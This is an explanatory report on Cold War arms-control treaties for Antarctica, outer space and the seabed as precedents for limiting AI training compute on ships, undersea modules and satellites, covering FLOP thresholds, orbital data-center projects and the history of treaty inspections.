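# Arms control in Antarctica, space and the seabed as a precedent for limiting AI computing at sea and in orbit

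## What would be capped, and what computing exists at sea and in orbit?

During the Cold War, three treaties barred certain military activities from places that no state governs. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserved Antarctica for peaceful purposes. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and the Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971 barred them from the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. Each treaty contains a place-based ban, which forbids an activity in one area but not elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union joined all three treaties and kept building nuclear weapons at home.

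Some researchers propose an international limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Nearly all of that computing is done in data centers on land, where some government can send inspectors. But companies have also sunk servers in the sea and launched them into orbit, and in November 2026 an American regulator authorized a network of up to one million data-center satellites. A limit that applied only within national borders would miss such facilities. Whether the three treaties offer a model for covering them depends partly on law, but also on how much hardware the limit would apply to and how much of it is already at sea or in orbit.

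The global commons are areas under no state's sovereignty, mainly the high seas, the deep seabed and outer space. Antarctica is usually included because the 1959 treaty froze the territorial claims there. A coastal state is sovereign over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometers) from its coast. In its exclusive economic zone, which continues out to 200 nautical miles, the state has economic rights, such as those over fish and wind power, but not sovereignty. The high seas begin beyond that. No treaty sets the altitude at which outer space begins, but every satellite in orbit is in outer space by any definition in use.

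### Training runs and compute caps

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A program feeds data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The size of a run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) that the chips carry out. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second. For language models, a common rule of thumb estimates the total FLOP as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. By this rule, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP.

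A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train a model. The most detailed draft of such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the treaty's authorities, and smaller runs would need neither.

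These limits are deliberately low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both would have been illegal under the limits. The argument for caution is that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and setting the limits too high could be catastrophic. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same number of operations each year, so even a low limit may not remain adequate. The draft therefore lets the parties change the thresholds and pairs them with restrictions on research. Because the thresholds are low, even a small facility at sea or in orbit would be enough to break them.

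In early December 2026, no binding international cap on AI training existed. The closest measure in force was a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must then do extra testing and reporting for the regulator, but may still train the model.

### States outside the treaty

If the United States and China signed such an agreement, it would not bind other states. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that has not consented to it, and Article 35 requires that a state accept any such duty expressly and in writing. Article 38 also allows a treaty's rule to become binding on outside states as customary international law, if states in general follow it and regard it as law. A new limit on computing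 would start with no such practice behind it.

A treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, so on land the gaps in its coverage are fixed territories. On the high seas and in orbit, the gaps move with the ship or satellite, because the state that registers the craft has authority over it. A barge registered in a non-member state could float beside one that the treaty covers without being bound by the treaty.

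Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover all countries. They estimated in November 2025 that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by the United States and China without global enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. They expect most other states to join under the two countries' influence, with benefits such as access to AI infrastructure for those that join and sanctions where persuasion fails. But they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

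### How small a cluster could break the limit

The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022 that can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent use when they estimate training costs. At that rate, one H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second and needs 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

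The draft defines a covered chip cluster as a set of linked AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s would need two years to finish the training run, and a developer would need about 390 to finish it in a month. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip including its share of processors, fans and networking. At that rate, 390 chips draw roughly half a megawatt.

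| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power drawn by the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 years | 1.3 kW |
| 16 | 2 years | 20 kW |
| 390 | 1 month | 0.5 MW |
| 1,650 | 1 week | 2.1 MW |

These figures somewhat understate what a violator would need. Many developers train with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at half the speed assumed here, and this would double the number of chips or the training time. Cooling would also add to the power. But the order of magnitude is right, and half a megawatt is tiny in an industry where a single large site can draw hundreds of megawatts. The threshold for monitoring is lower still, at 10^22 FLOP, which one eight-chip server would pass in about two weeks.

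### Computing in orbit

The largest orbital project by far belongs to SpaceX, the American rocket company that also runs the Starlink internet satellites. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite operators to use radio frequencies, approved SpaceX's application for Starmind, a constellation of up to one million satellites that would serve as data centers. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines in the order: one satellite by 25 November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

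CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* (2026) reports that the authorization is conditional. The satellites may fly at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. They are to communicate mainly by laser, with radio only for backup and emergencies, and SpaceX must stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference. The FCC postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere. Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had objected. The commission answered that effects on astronomy and the environment fall outside its jurisdiction.

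On the figures below, about four of these satellites could supply the half megawatt needed to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page gives the first design, AI1, a computing payload of 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. TechSpot (2026) likens each satellite to a single AI server rack wrapped in solar arrays and radiators, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, made the same comparison with an Nvidia rack rated at 140 kilowatts.

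*One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on a trading news site, gives a higher figure of 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, which would bring the number down to three. That figure may describe a later design, but the manufacturer's own is safer to use. A million satellites at 120 kilowatts would run 120 gigawatts of computing. By comparison, Heffernan calculates from International Energy Agency data that all the data centers on Earth drew about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025.

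Counting in H100s understates what a satellite could do, since newer chips perform far more operations per watt. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for orbit that it designed with SpaceX. It fits 72 of Nvidia's Rubin AI chips and 36 ordinary processors into a third of the space of the ground version. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, adds that other companies' AI spacecraft might carry it too.

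Nvidia has not published its performance in orbit, but the company's reference design for data centers on land allows a rough estimate. The design, which Heffernan cites, uses 100 megawatts for 40,000 Rubin chips with a combined rating of 2 × 10^21 operations per second. That is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, so a satellite with 120 kilowatts could power 48 of them. The rating applies to running finished models with very coarse 4-bit numbers. If training runs at a third of that speed and the chips again spend half their time waiting, the 48 chips would perform about 4 × 10^17 useful operations per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. One satellite might therefore do in a month what the H100 calculation assigns to four satellites.

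None of these satellites has been launched yet. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*, reports that the first launch is planned for 2027, and SpaceX expects its Texas factory to start producing thousands of satellites in late 2027 at the earliest. The FCC's deadline for the first satellite is six years after that, which leaves ample room for delay. SpaceX presents Starmind as a service that computes answers in orbit and sends them to users. This is inference, which means running models that are already trained, so a cap on training would not cover it. But the same chips can also train models, so an inspector would want to know what a satellite was computing as well as what hardware it carried.

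Larger runs would have to spread across many satellites, and the links between them would become the bottleneck, because chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly. SpaceX has said its optical links would have petabit capacity, according to an FCC notice of February 2026. Google's Project Suncatcher starts from this problem. When Google announced it in November 2025, it was a research project with tests on the ground and nothing in orbit. Its researchers sketched a cluster of 81 satellites flying within a kilometer or so of one another, close enough for very fast laser links, and put one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam to test its resistance to radiation. Google and the satellite company Planet plan to launch two prototypes by early 2027.

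The computers launched so far are much smaller. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100. The following month the company announced that it had run a version of Google's Gemma model on the satellite and had trained NanoGPT, a language model small enough for teaching, on the works of Shakespeare. The draft agreement counts chips of this type, but the training run was many orders of magnitude below the cap. At the rate used above, a single H100 would have to run continuously for about four months to reach even the monitored threshold.

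China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. The company ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, a government-backed research institute, run the project and plan to expand it to about 2,800 satellites. The first 12 are meant to process data in orbit, such as images from their own instruments, and send down only the results. Together they are rated at 5 × 10^15 operations per second, which is about what two or three H100s deliver with 8-bit numbers and well short of one covered chip cluster.

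More orbital data centers are planned, under several governments. The Secure World Foundation, an American organization concerned with the sustainable use of space, keeps a list of companies planning them. Smith counts nine on the list, five of them American. Those five need FCC approval for their radio links, and by late November only SpaceX had it. The other four answer to regulators in other countries.

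### Computing at sea

Underwater data centers have a longer record than orbital ones. They appeal because cold water carries off heat cheaply. Microsoft began Project Natick with a capsule that spent a little over three months off the coast of California in 2015. In 2018 it lowered a larger one, with 864 servers, to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, at a depth of about 35 meters. Its 240-kilowatt power supply would be enough for roughly 190 H100s. When engineers raised the capsule in 2020, its servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable set on land, probably because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside to jostle the equipment. Both capsules lay close to shore, in American and British waters. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had ended the project.

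China has gone furthest toward commercial use of undersea data centers. The company Highlander sank its first commercial module off Lingshui, Hainan, in 2023. In February 2025 it added a second, with more than 400 servers that customers use for AI and other work. A larger project, about ten kilometers off Shanghai's Lin-gang district, gets most of its power from offshore wind. Its builders finished construction in October 2025. The project's planned capacity is 24 megawatts, including 2.3 in the first stage.

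If that first stage ran only H100s, its 2.3 megawatts would support about 1,800 of them, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. So a facility at sea large enough to break the cap is already practical. The example is less relevant to the argument about the commons, because both Chinese sites are within 12 nautical miles of the coast. China could regulate them or open them to inspectors just as it could a warehouse in Shanghai.

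Most floating data centers also stay near land. The American company Nautilus built one of about seven megawatts on a barge at the inland river port of Stockton, California. In July 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Karpowership, a Turkish operator of floating power plants, agreed to develop a data center of 20 to 73 megawatts on a converted ship, with a target date of 2027. The ship would get power from another ship alongside or from the shore, and would use cables to land for data. It would therefore operate in or near a port, although it could sail elsewhere, unlike a data center in a building.

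Few people have proposed computing on the open ocean. Panthalassa, a company in Oregon, is developing wave-powered floats that would carry AI chips far from shore and send results back by satellite. The best-known scheme for escaping regulation this way was satire. In 2023 Del Complex, a fictional corporation, advertised barges in international waters, each with 10,000 H100s, as a refuge from AI laws, and some people took the offer seriously. By the arithmetic above, one barge would have drawn about 13 megawatts and taken a little over a day to reach 10^24 FLOP.

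No developer has announced training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) at sea or in orbit. In early December 2026, the hardware needed to train one was not in orbit. The obstacle at sea is less technical. A developer with a few thousand chips could install them in a hull or a sunken module, but has little reason to while land, power lines and permits are still available ashore.

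## How does the Antarctic Treaty let states inspect each other?

If a developer moved its chips beyond national territory, other governments would need a legal right to inspect them. The Antarctic Treaty has provided such a right over a whole continent since 1961. Any of 29 governments can now send a team into another country's research station without asking permission or giving a reason.

### The bargain of 1959

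Twelve states signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. All had done research in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific program of 1957–58. *The Antarctic Treaty*, which the United Nations published in 1961, applies to the area south of 60 degrees south latitude, including the ice shelves.

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes only. It prohibits any military measures, such as military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests. Soldiers and military equipment may still come for research or other peaceful work, since expeditions often depend on military transport. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, but a state may still run a station or a ship on nuclear power.

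Sovereignty was harder to settle, and Article IV postpones the question. Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom each claim part of the continent, and three of the claims overlap. The United States and Russia have made no claims but say they have a basis for doing so. Under Article IV, a state that joins the treaty neither gives up its own claim nor recognizes anyone else's. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one. A claimant can therefore admit foreign inspectors without giving up its claim to the land.

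A civilian data center would break none of these rules. If an activity conflicts with the treaty's purposes, Article X requires the parties to make "appropriate efforts" to prevent it, even if the state responsible never joined the treaty.

### Who may inspect, and what they may see

Article VII gives the right of inspection to the consultative parties, the states that make decisions at the treaty's regular meetings. The 12 original signatories have this status permanently. A state that joined later qualifies only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, and in practice the existing consultative parties must all agree to admit it. Of the treaty's 58 parties, 29 are consultative.

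Admission to consultative status has become political. The South African news outlet Daily Maverick (2026) reports that Ukraine has blocked Belarus, and that China and Russia have blocked Canada. *48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026), the communiqué from the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, records no consensus on Belarus, Canada or Türkiye. Belarus therefore cannot send inspectors, although it must open its own station to them, as it did for an Australian team in 2020.

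A consultative party starts an inspection by appointing observers, who must be its own nationals, and giving their names to the other consultative parties. It does not have to disclose where they are going. The observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time and inspect every station, installation and piece of equipment. They may also inspect ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload cargo or people. Any consultative party may also observe any area from the air.

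The observers need no evidence of wrongdoing. In this respect the system is more generous than a challenge inspection, an on-site visit made at another party's request to a place suspected of a violation. A state can also act alone. American negotiators insisted on this because they had struggled to run inspections with several other countries during the Korean War, as William Muntean, a former State Department official, explains in CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

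Article VII also requires each party to tell the others in advance about its planned expeditions, the stations its nationals occupy, and any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring. Inspectors can then compare what they find with what the state declared. In 2012 the parties agreed to file these notices in an online database, the Electronic Information Exchange System.

### Courts and the high seas

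Article VIII makes observers subject only to the jurisdiction of their own state while they are doing their work in Antarctica. Without this rule, a state claiming territory there could prosecute an observer whose conduct it disliked. The observer's government would then have to accept the foreign court's authority or reopen the dispute over sovereignty that Article IV had set aside. The rule also covers scientists on exchange between stations, and the staff who accompany either group. The treaty does not settle who has jurisdiction over everyone else in Antarctica.

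Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas within the treaty area. A ship there normally answers only to its flag state, where it is registered, so Article VII opens ships to inspection only at points where they load or unload. The inspection right is therefore weakest in open water, where a floating data center would be. If a barge stayed at sea at 65 degrees south and trained a model on chips loaded at a port elsewhere, inspectors could fly over it but would have no clear right to board.

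### The record since 1963

New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, at the American stations McMurdo and South Pole. An American team followed in 1964 and visited several countries' stations, two of them Soviet. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the team to preserve the friendly relations the United States had with every state active in Antarctica. American officials hoped the visits would provide experience for later arms-control treaties, at a time when the Soviet Union was refusing inspection elsewhere.

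The Antarctic Treaty Secretariat keeps a database of inspections. In March 2024, Muntean reported that it listed 60, the latest in February 2020. The Australian Antarctic Division, the government agency that runs Australia's stations, also lists an inspection of two French stations in December 2023, and an American team carried out another inspection in January 2026. That brings the total to at least 62, or about one a year.

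The number of US inspections depends on how they are counted. In 2024, Muntean put the total at 17, but *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) calls the January 2026 inspection the country's 16th. Either total is the highest of any country. The United Kingdom has made only eight inspections but has covered 138 sites, the most of any country. Twelve countries carried out inspections during the treaty's first three decades and 22 during the next three. China has inspected twice, in 1990 and 2015. Russia joined the United States for two inspections in 2012.

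Inspections cover Antarctica unevenly. States with territorial claims mostly inspect the areas they claim, and Argentina and Chile have never inspected outside theirs. Tony Press, a former head of the Australian Antarctic Division, and Jeffrey McGee, a law professor, write in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2026) that inspectors rarely visit many facilities and have never visited some. They attribute the gaps mainly to the weather and the cost of ships and aircraft.

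Inspections of some stations are decades apart. Before Australia's 2023 visit, France's Dumont d'Urville station had gone 28 years without an inspection, and its Robert Guillard station had never had one. Australian observers flew over Russia's Molodezhnaya station in 2010, but the 2020 inspection was the first on the ground since 1983, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020). That same summer, an Australian team and an American team each inspected South Korea's Jang Bogo station and a Chinese construction site on Inexpressible Island.

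Inspectors who reach a station cannot always get inside. During the 2010–11 season, an Australian team visited Gondwana, a German station that operates only in summer, and found it empty and locked. The team could examine only the outside of the buildings, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Oates Land to inland*. The treaty gives observers a right of access, but it does not require the operator to leave someone at the station to let them in.

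Most of what inspectors report has little to do with weapons. In 1991 the parties adopted a Protocol on Environmental Protection, which came into force in 1998, bans mining and requires environmental assessments. Article 14 of the Protocol provides for separate inspections, which a team usually carries out on the same trip as those under the Treaty. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Antarctic Peninsula under the microscope* describes a typical result from 2005, when inspectors commented on fuel storage and waste, and found research that ranged from world-class to basic observations. In 2020 the Australian team had full access to the six sites it inspected, four of which no one had inspected before, and judged all of them compliant.

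### The American inspection of 2020

Muntean led the American team that worked along the Ross Sea in early 2020 and described the whole inspection for CSIS. In December 2019, the United States sent the other parties the names of the team's members and their agencies, but not their destinations. The team included national security officials from the State Department and the Coast Guard, and specialists in polar science and the environment from two other agencies. They prepared by reading the notices in the online database and other public information.

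About 36 hours before reaching the first station, the team told all three stations on its route that it was coming. The treaty does not require this notice, but inspectors give it as a courtesy, to avoid disrupting research and to lower the risk of an accident on arrival. Press and McGee say that most inspected facilities get some notice for safety reasons. The Americans did not inform New Zealand, which claims the area. This emphasized that no country's claim can delay an inspection.

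The team visited Jang Bogo, Italy's Mario Zucchelli station and the Chinese site on Inexpressible Island, along with a specially protected natural area and a runway that Italy was building. The inspectors had access to every part of each station's buildings and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, which Article I allows for peaceful work.

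Much of the resulting report was practical. It noted that flights bound for McMurdo, about 200 miles away, could use the Italian runway in bad weather. The inspectors urged the Chinese station to communicate more with its neighbors, partly so that McMurdo would not have to send help in every emergency. They also pressed China to submit its final environmental evaluation. They found no violations of the rules on peaceful use, and the United States gave the report to the other parties and published it. China completed its evaluation in October 2021. The report may have hastened this, although the protocol already required it.

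### Weak enforcement and dual-use stations

A worse finding would not have led to an automatic penalty. Observers' reports go to the consultative parties, which can adopt measures only unanimously, so an accused state that is a consultative party could block any action against itself. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if every state involved consents. *Antarctic Treaty*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, notes that no administrative body oversees the treaty's implementation.

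That leaves publicity as the main source of pressure, but journalists cannot attend the meetings. The parties have become somewhat more open. *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reported that they released the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting within a month, possibly a record.

Advance notice works less well than the inspections. In the decade to 2023, only 10 of the 29 consultative parties filed their annual report every year, according to CSIS, and China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Almost no party reports its military personnel and equipment, even though Article VII requires it. At their Hiroshima meeting, the parties adopted a resolution urging governments to "redouble efforts" to use the reporting database.

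These missing notices make the most serious current accusation harder to judge. After the January 2026 inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the Trump administration believes China is militarizing some of its bases and keeps undeclared soldiers there. He offered no evidence. Undeclared soldiers would break the rule on notice, but because almost no state declares any, their presence alone would not show that China has a secret military program.

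Other suspicions concern dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research group, cites a report that four Chinese stations can serve as reference stations for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. Reference stations help keep the system accurate for both military and civilian users. The center also repeats a 2023 warning from CSIS that a satellite ground station at Qinling, China's station on Inexpressible Island, might intercept Australian and New Zealand communications and collect data from rockets launched in both countries. The American inspection team of 2020 saw Qinling four years before it opened, and the 2026 team went to a different region.

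Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, told Daily Maverick that the evidence of such breaches is "weak" and that nearly all the allegations come from right-wing think tanks. Other countries besides China have equipment of this kind. Muntean wants the United States to also examine the Antarctic infrastructure for the American, Russian and European navigation systems. Germany has long run a satellite receiving station on the Antarctic Peninsula, which is among the sites listed in the U.S. Department of State's *United States Antarctic Inspection Team 2006* (2006). The treaty also permits military equipment that serves a peaceful purpose, so finding a dish proves little unless the inspector knows who receives the data and what they do with it.

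Press and McGee deliberately take no side in this dispute. They see the purpose of inspections as mutual assurance, in which each state learns enough about the others to keep trusting that they obey the rules. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same case. This argument is convincing for the dangers that worried the negotiators in 1959, since a missile base would be hard to hide from a visitor. It is weaker for equipment that can be lawful or unlawful depending on its use.

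The protocol's mining ban has this problem too, because it exempts scientific research. Hemmings argues that Russia's seismic surveys for oil and gas break the ban, but a survey might look much the same to an inspector on board whether it was for science or prospecting.

### What an inspector would learn in a server hall

An AI chip is similarly dual-use, because it can train a new model or run an existing one. A team inspecting a server hall with Article VII rights could count the machines, read the model numbers, have a few cases opened, and compare the number of chips with the power supply and cooling. It could also look for the fast network links that large training runs need, although big models may also need such links to answer users.

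Such inspections would be enough to apply the hardware threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Three standard eight-chip servers exceed the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The 390 chips that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month would fill about 49 servers, which inspectors could easily distinguish from a station's office computers. A complete ban on such clusters in Antarctica would suit the treaty's methods well, since inspectors would only have to find the machines to establish a violation.

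The inspectors would learn much less about what the computers were doing. A server looks the same whether it is training a model or answering questions. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of the jobs the chips had run and some assurance that the operator had not altered those records. Article VII opens "installations and equipment" to inspection but does not mention records or data. A government could argue that the right to inspect a computer does not include the right to read the data on it, especially if the data belonged to a company's customers.

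Advance warning would also help an operator hiding a banned training run far more than it would have helped a state hiding missiles in Antarctica. Nobody could ship 49 servers off the continent in 36 hours, but an operator could stop a run in minutes, save the unfinished model and give the chips a permitted task, then resume the run when the inspectors left. Even a surprise visit would show only what the chips were doing that day. Molodezhnaya went 37 years without an inspection on the ground, long enough for several hundred month-long runs. To enforce a limit on training itself, inspectors would need a reliable record of what the chips had done between visits, and the Antarctic Treaty does not require anyone to keep one.

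## What does the Outer Space Treaty ban in orbit, and who checks?

The Outer Space Treaty bans less in orbit than the Antarctic Treaty bans in Antarctica, and its inspection system is weaker. States may visit each other's stations on the Moon by arrangement, but they have no right to inspect satellites in orbit, where companies plan to put data centers.

### The two paragraphs of Article IV

The treaty's arms-control rules are in Article IV. In its first paragraph, the parties undertake "not to place in orbit around the earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also undertake not to install such weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way.

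The second paragraph applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which it reserves for exclusively peaceful purposes. According to Defense Daily's summary, it prohibits military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests of any kind there. The rule is close to Article I of the Antarctic Treaty. The Outer Space Treaty's negotiators did not extend it to orbit, where both superpowers already had military satellites.

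The treaty allows the satellites that armed forces use to photograph other countries, guide weapons and relay orders. It also allows a ballistic missile to carry a nuclear warhead through space, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* confirms, because the missile falls back to Earth without entering orbit.

The Outer Space Treaty allows conventional weapons to stay in orbit permanently. On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US secretary of the Air Force, said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", the first official acknowledgment of this kind. The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said that his personnel were already operating them (West, *U.S. Weapons in Orbit*, 2026). Neither official described the weapons, which could be jammers rather than devices that destroy satellites. The Arms Control Association's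 *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) notes that the treaty does not ban deploying either kind.

Some analysts conclude from the treaty's repeated references to peaceful use that it bars every weapon in space. The practice of the major space powers contradicts this stricter reading, and so does Article IV, whose ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit would be redundant if the treaty already banned all weapons.

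The term "weapons of mass destruction" is less clear, because the treaty does not define it. In 1948, a UN commission defined it as nuclear, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any later weapon with comparable effects. *Beyond Nuclear*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, discusses whether that last category could include a weapon that Russia is reportedly developing against Starlink satellites. The weapon might resemble a nuclear explosion in that it would affect a whole zone of space. A data center would not be a weapon of mass destruction under any reading of the term.

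### From a resolution to a treaty

In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometers above the Pacific. The blast damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). President John F. Kennedy's administration also worried about the political effect of Soviet nuclear weapons constantly passing overhead, and in 1963 it arranged an agreement with Moscow to prevent this, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*.

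The US-Soviet agreement took the form of Resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament*, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 17 October 1963. The resolution welcomed the two governments' stated intention not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space, and called on all states to refrain from stationing them there. Four years later, Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty made much the same wording legally binding.

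The Soviet Union made the 1963 agreement conditional on there being no inspections of payloads before launch, so the United States would have to rely on national technical means, meaning its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, a history based on declassified American files, argues that Washington could accept this because the resolution was not binding and so created no obligation to verify it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in space that same year, was binding, and the United States launched the Vela satellites to detect the radiation from a test. But a warhead sitting in orbit gives off far less radiation than an explosion.

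### What American officials thought they could verify

Verification became an issue again when the ban was about to become law. President Lyndon Johnson's administration said publicly that American capabilities were "sufficient for national security". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, had accepted the treaty in September 1966, but wrote that the United States could not verify whether a satellite carried a weapon of mass destruction, and that this seriously concerned them.

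A Defense Department memo of February 1967, which prepared officials for questions from Congress, explains how both statements could be true. American radar could easily detect a satellite in low orbit, and the department was very confident it could detect any launch. But it could not reliably tell a satellite carrying a nuclear weapon from one without. If the owner disguised the weapon, identification might be impossible. Another memo a week later conceded that a state could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit, but not a large number, without the United States finding out.

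The administration thought it could tolerate that. According to a December 1966 paper quoted in The Space Review, it reasoned that one weapon in space would not upset the strategic balance. To gain an advantage, the Soviet Union would need many weapons and a large supporting program, which would be very hard to hide. The United States only had to notice such a program in time to respond.

Far fewer undetected violations would be enough to undermine a compute cap. One satellite of SpaceX's planned design might reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. If the links between satellites were fast enough, a hundred of them could do a hundred times as much in that time. They would make up only one ten-thousandth of the approved constellation, and an inspector who saw all of it would have no reason to single them out.

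### Visits on the Moon but not in orbit

Article XII opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of the other parties on a reciprocal basis. The visiting state must give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult and take safety precautions.

When the American delegation negotiated the treaty in 1966, it wanted inspection rules closer to the Antarctic system. The Soviet side objected that unannounced visits could be dangerous, a reasonable concern for a pressurized building on an airless surface, and insisted on prearranged and reciprocal access. The Americans gave way because they believed it would be obvious if a state used safety as an excuse to keep inspectors out. The rule has had little use because no state has built a station on the Moon.

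Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union proposed access to satellites in orbit. The United States was as protective of its satellites as the Soviet Union was, and told its negotiators to abandon the talks if such access became a requirement. The treaty would therefore require a data center on the Moon to admit visitors, but not one in low Earth orbit, even though low Earth orbit is far easier to reach.

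Johnson's officials then looked for any right to inspect satellites that remained under the treaty. A Defense Department memo argued that nothing prohibited a close look at a satellite as long as the inspection caused no harmful interference. In April 1967, the State Department's legal adviser went further and said that a state with strong reason to believe a satellite carried a banned weapon could challenge the owner and, if doubts remained, take steps to protect itself under the general law of self-defense.

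Under this theory, the owner of a satellite had no duty to cooperate, unlike the host of an Antarctic inspection. The theory also relied on the danger of a nuclear weapon overhead, and a government would find it harder to claim self-defense against a computer that might be training a model.

### The bomb that stopped short of an orbit

A dispute over the meaning of "in orbit" arose less than four weeks after the treaty took effect on 10 October 1967. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing what the Pentagon called a fractional orbital bombardment system. By then American experts had tracked eleven test launches in 14 months, according to Time's *The Space Bomb*.

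*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), the Pentagon's transcript, describes the weapon. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles (1,300 kilometers), then arcs down to its target. The Soviet vehicle would enter an orbit only about 100 miles up. About three minutes before impact, and usually before completing one orbit, it would fire a rocket to slow itself and drop out of orbit. By flying low, it could avoid some American early-warning radars and hit bombers before they took off. McNamara thought that the loss of accuracy and payload outweighed the advantage of surprise, and a new type of American radar would restore about 15 minutes of warning.

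When a reporter asked about the treaty, McNamara said that the Soviets had agreed not to put warheads in "full orbit", and that this was a fractional orbit and so not a violation. The treaty does not contain the word "full". Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the council that advised the president on space, objected the next day. He wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way around the Earth, even if its operator brings it down earlier. In his view, the tests were lawful under the treaty only if the vehicles carried no warhead.

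Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, agreed that the main point was the absence of a warhead. The treaty banned carrying nuclear weapons but left states free to develop and even test systems that could carry them. But he rejected Welsh's definition of an orbit. He thought the negotiators had meant to stop states from keeping bombs overhead in peacetime for terror or blackmail, and that a weapon for use only in war was more like an ordinary missile.

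The State Department cabled this position to every American embassy on 10 November. It said that even a test with a live warhead would not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. The department had not known about McNamara's announcement in advance, and some of its officials had argued that the treaty was not limited to full orbits.

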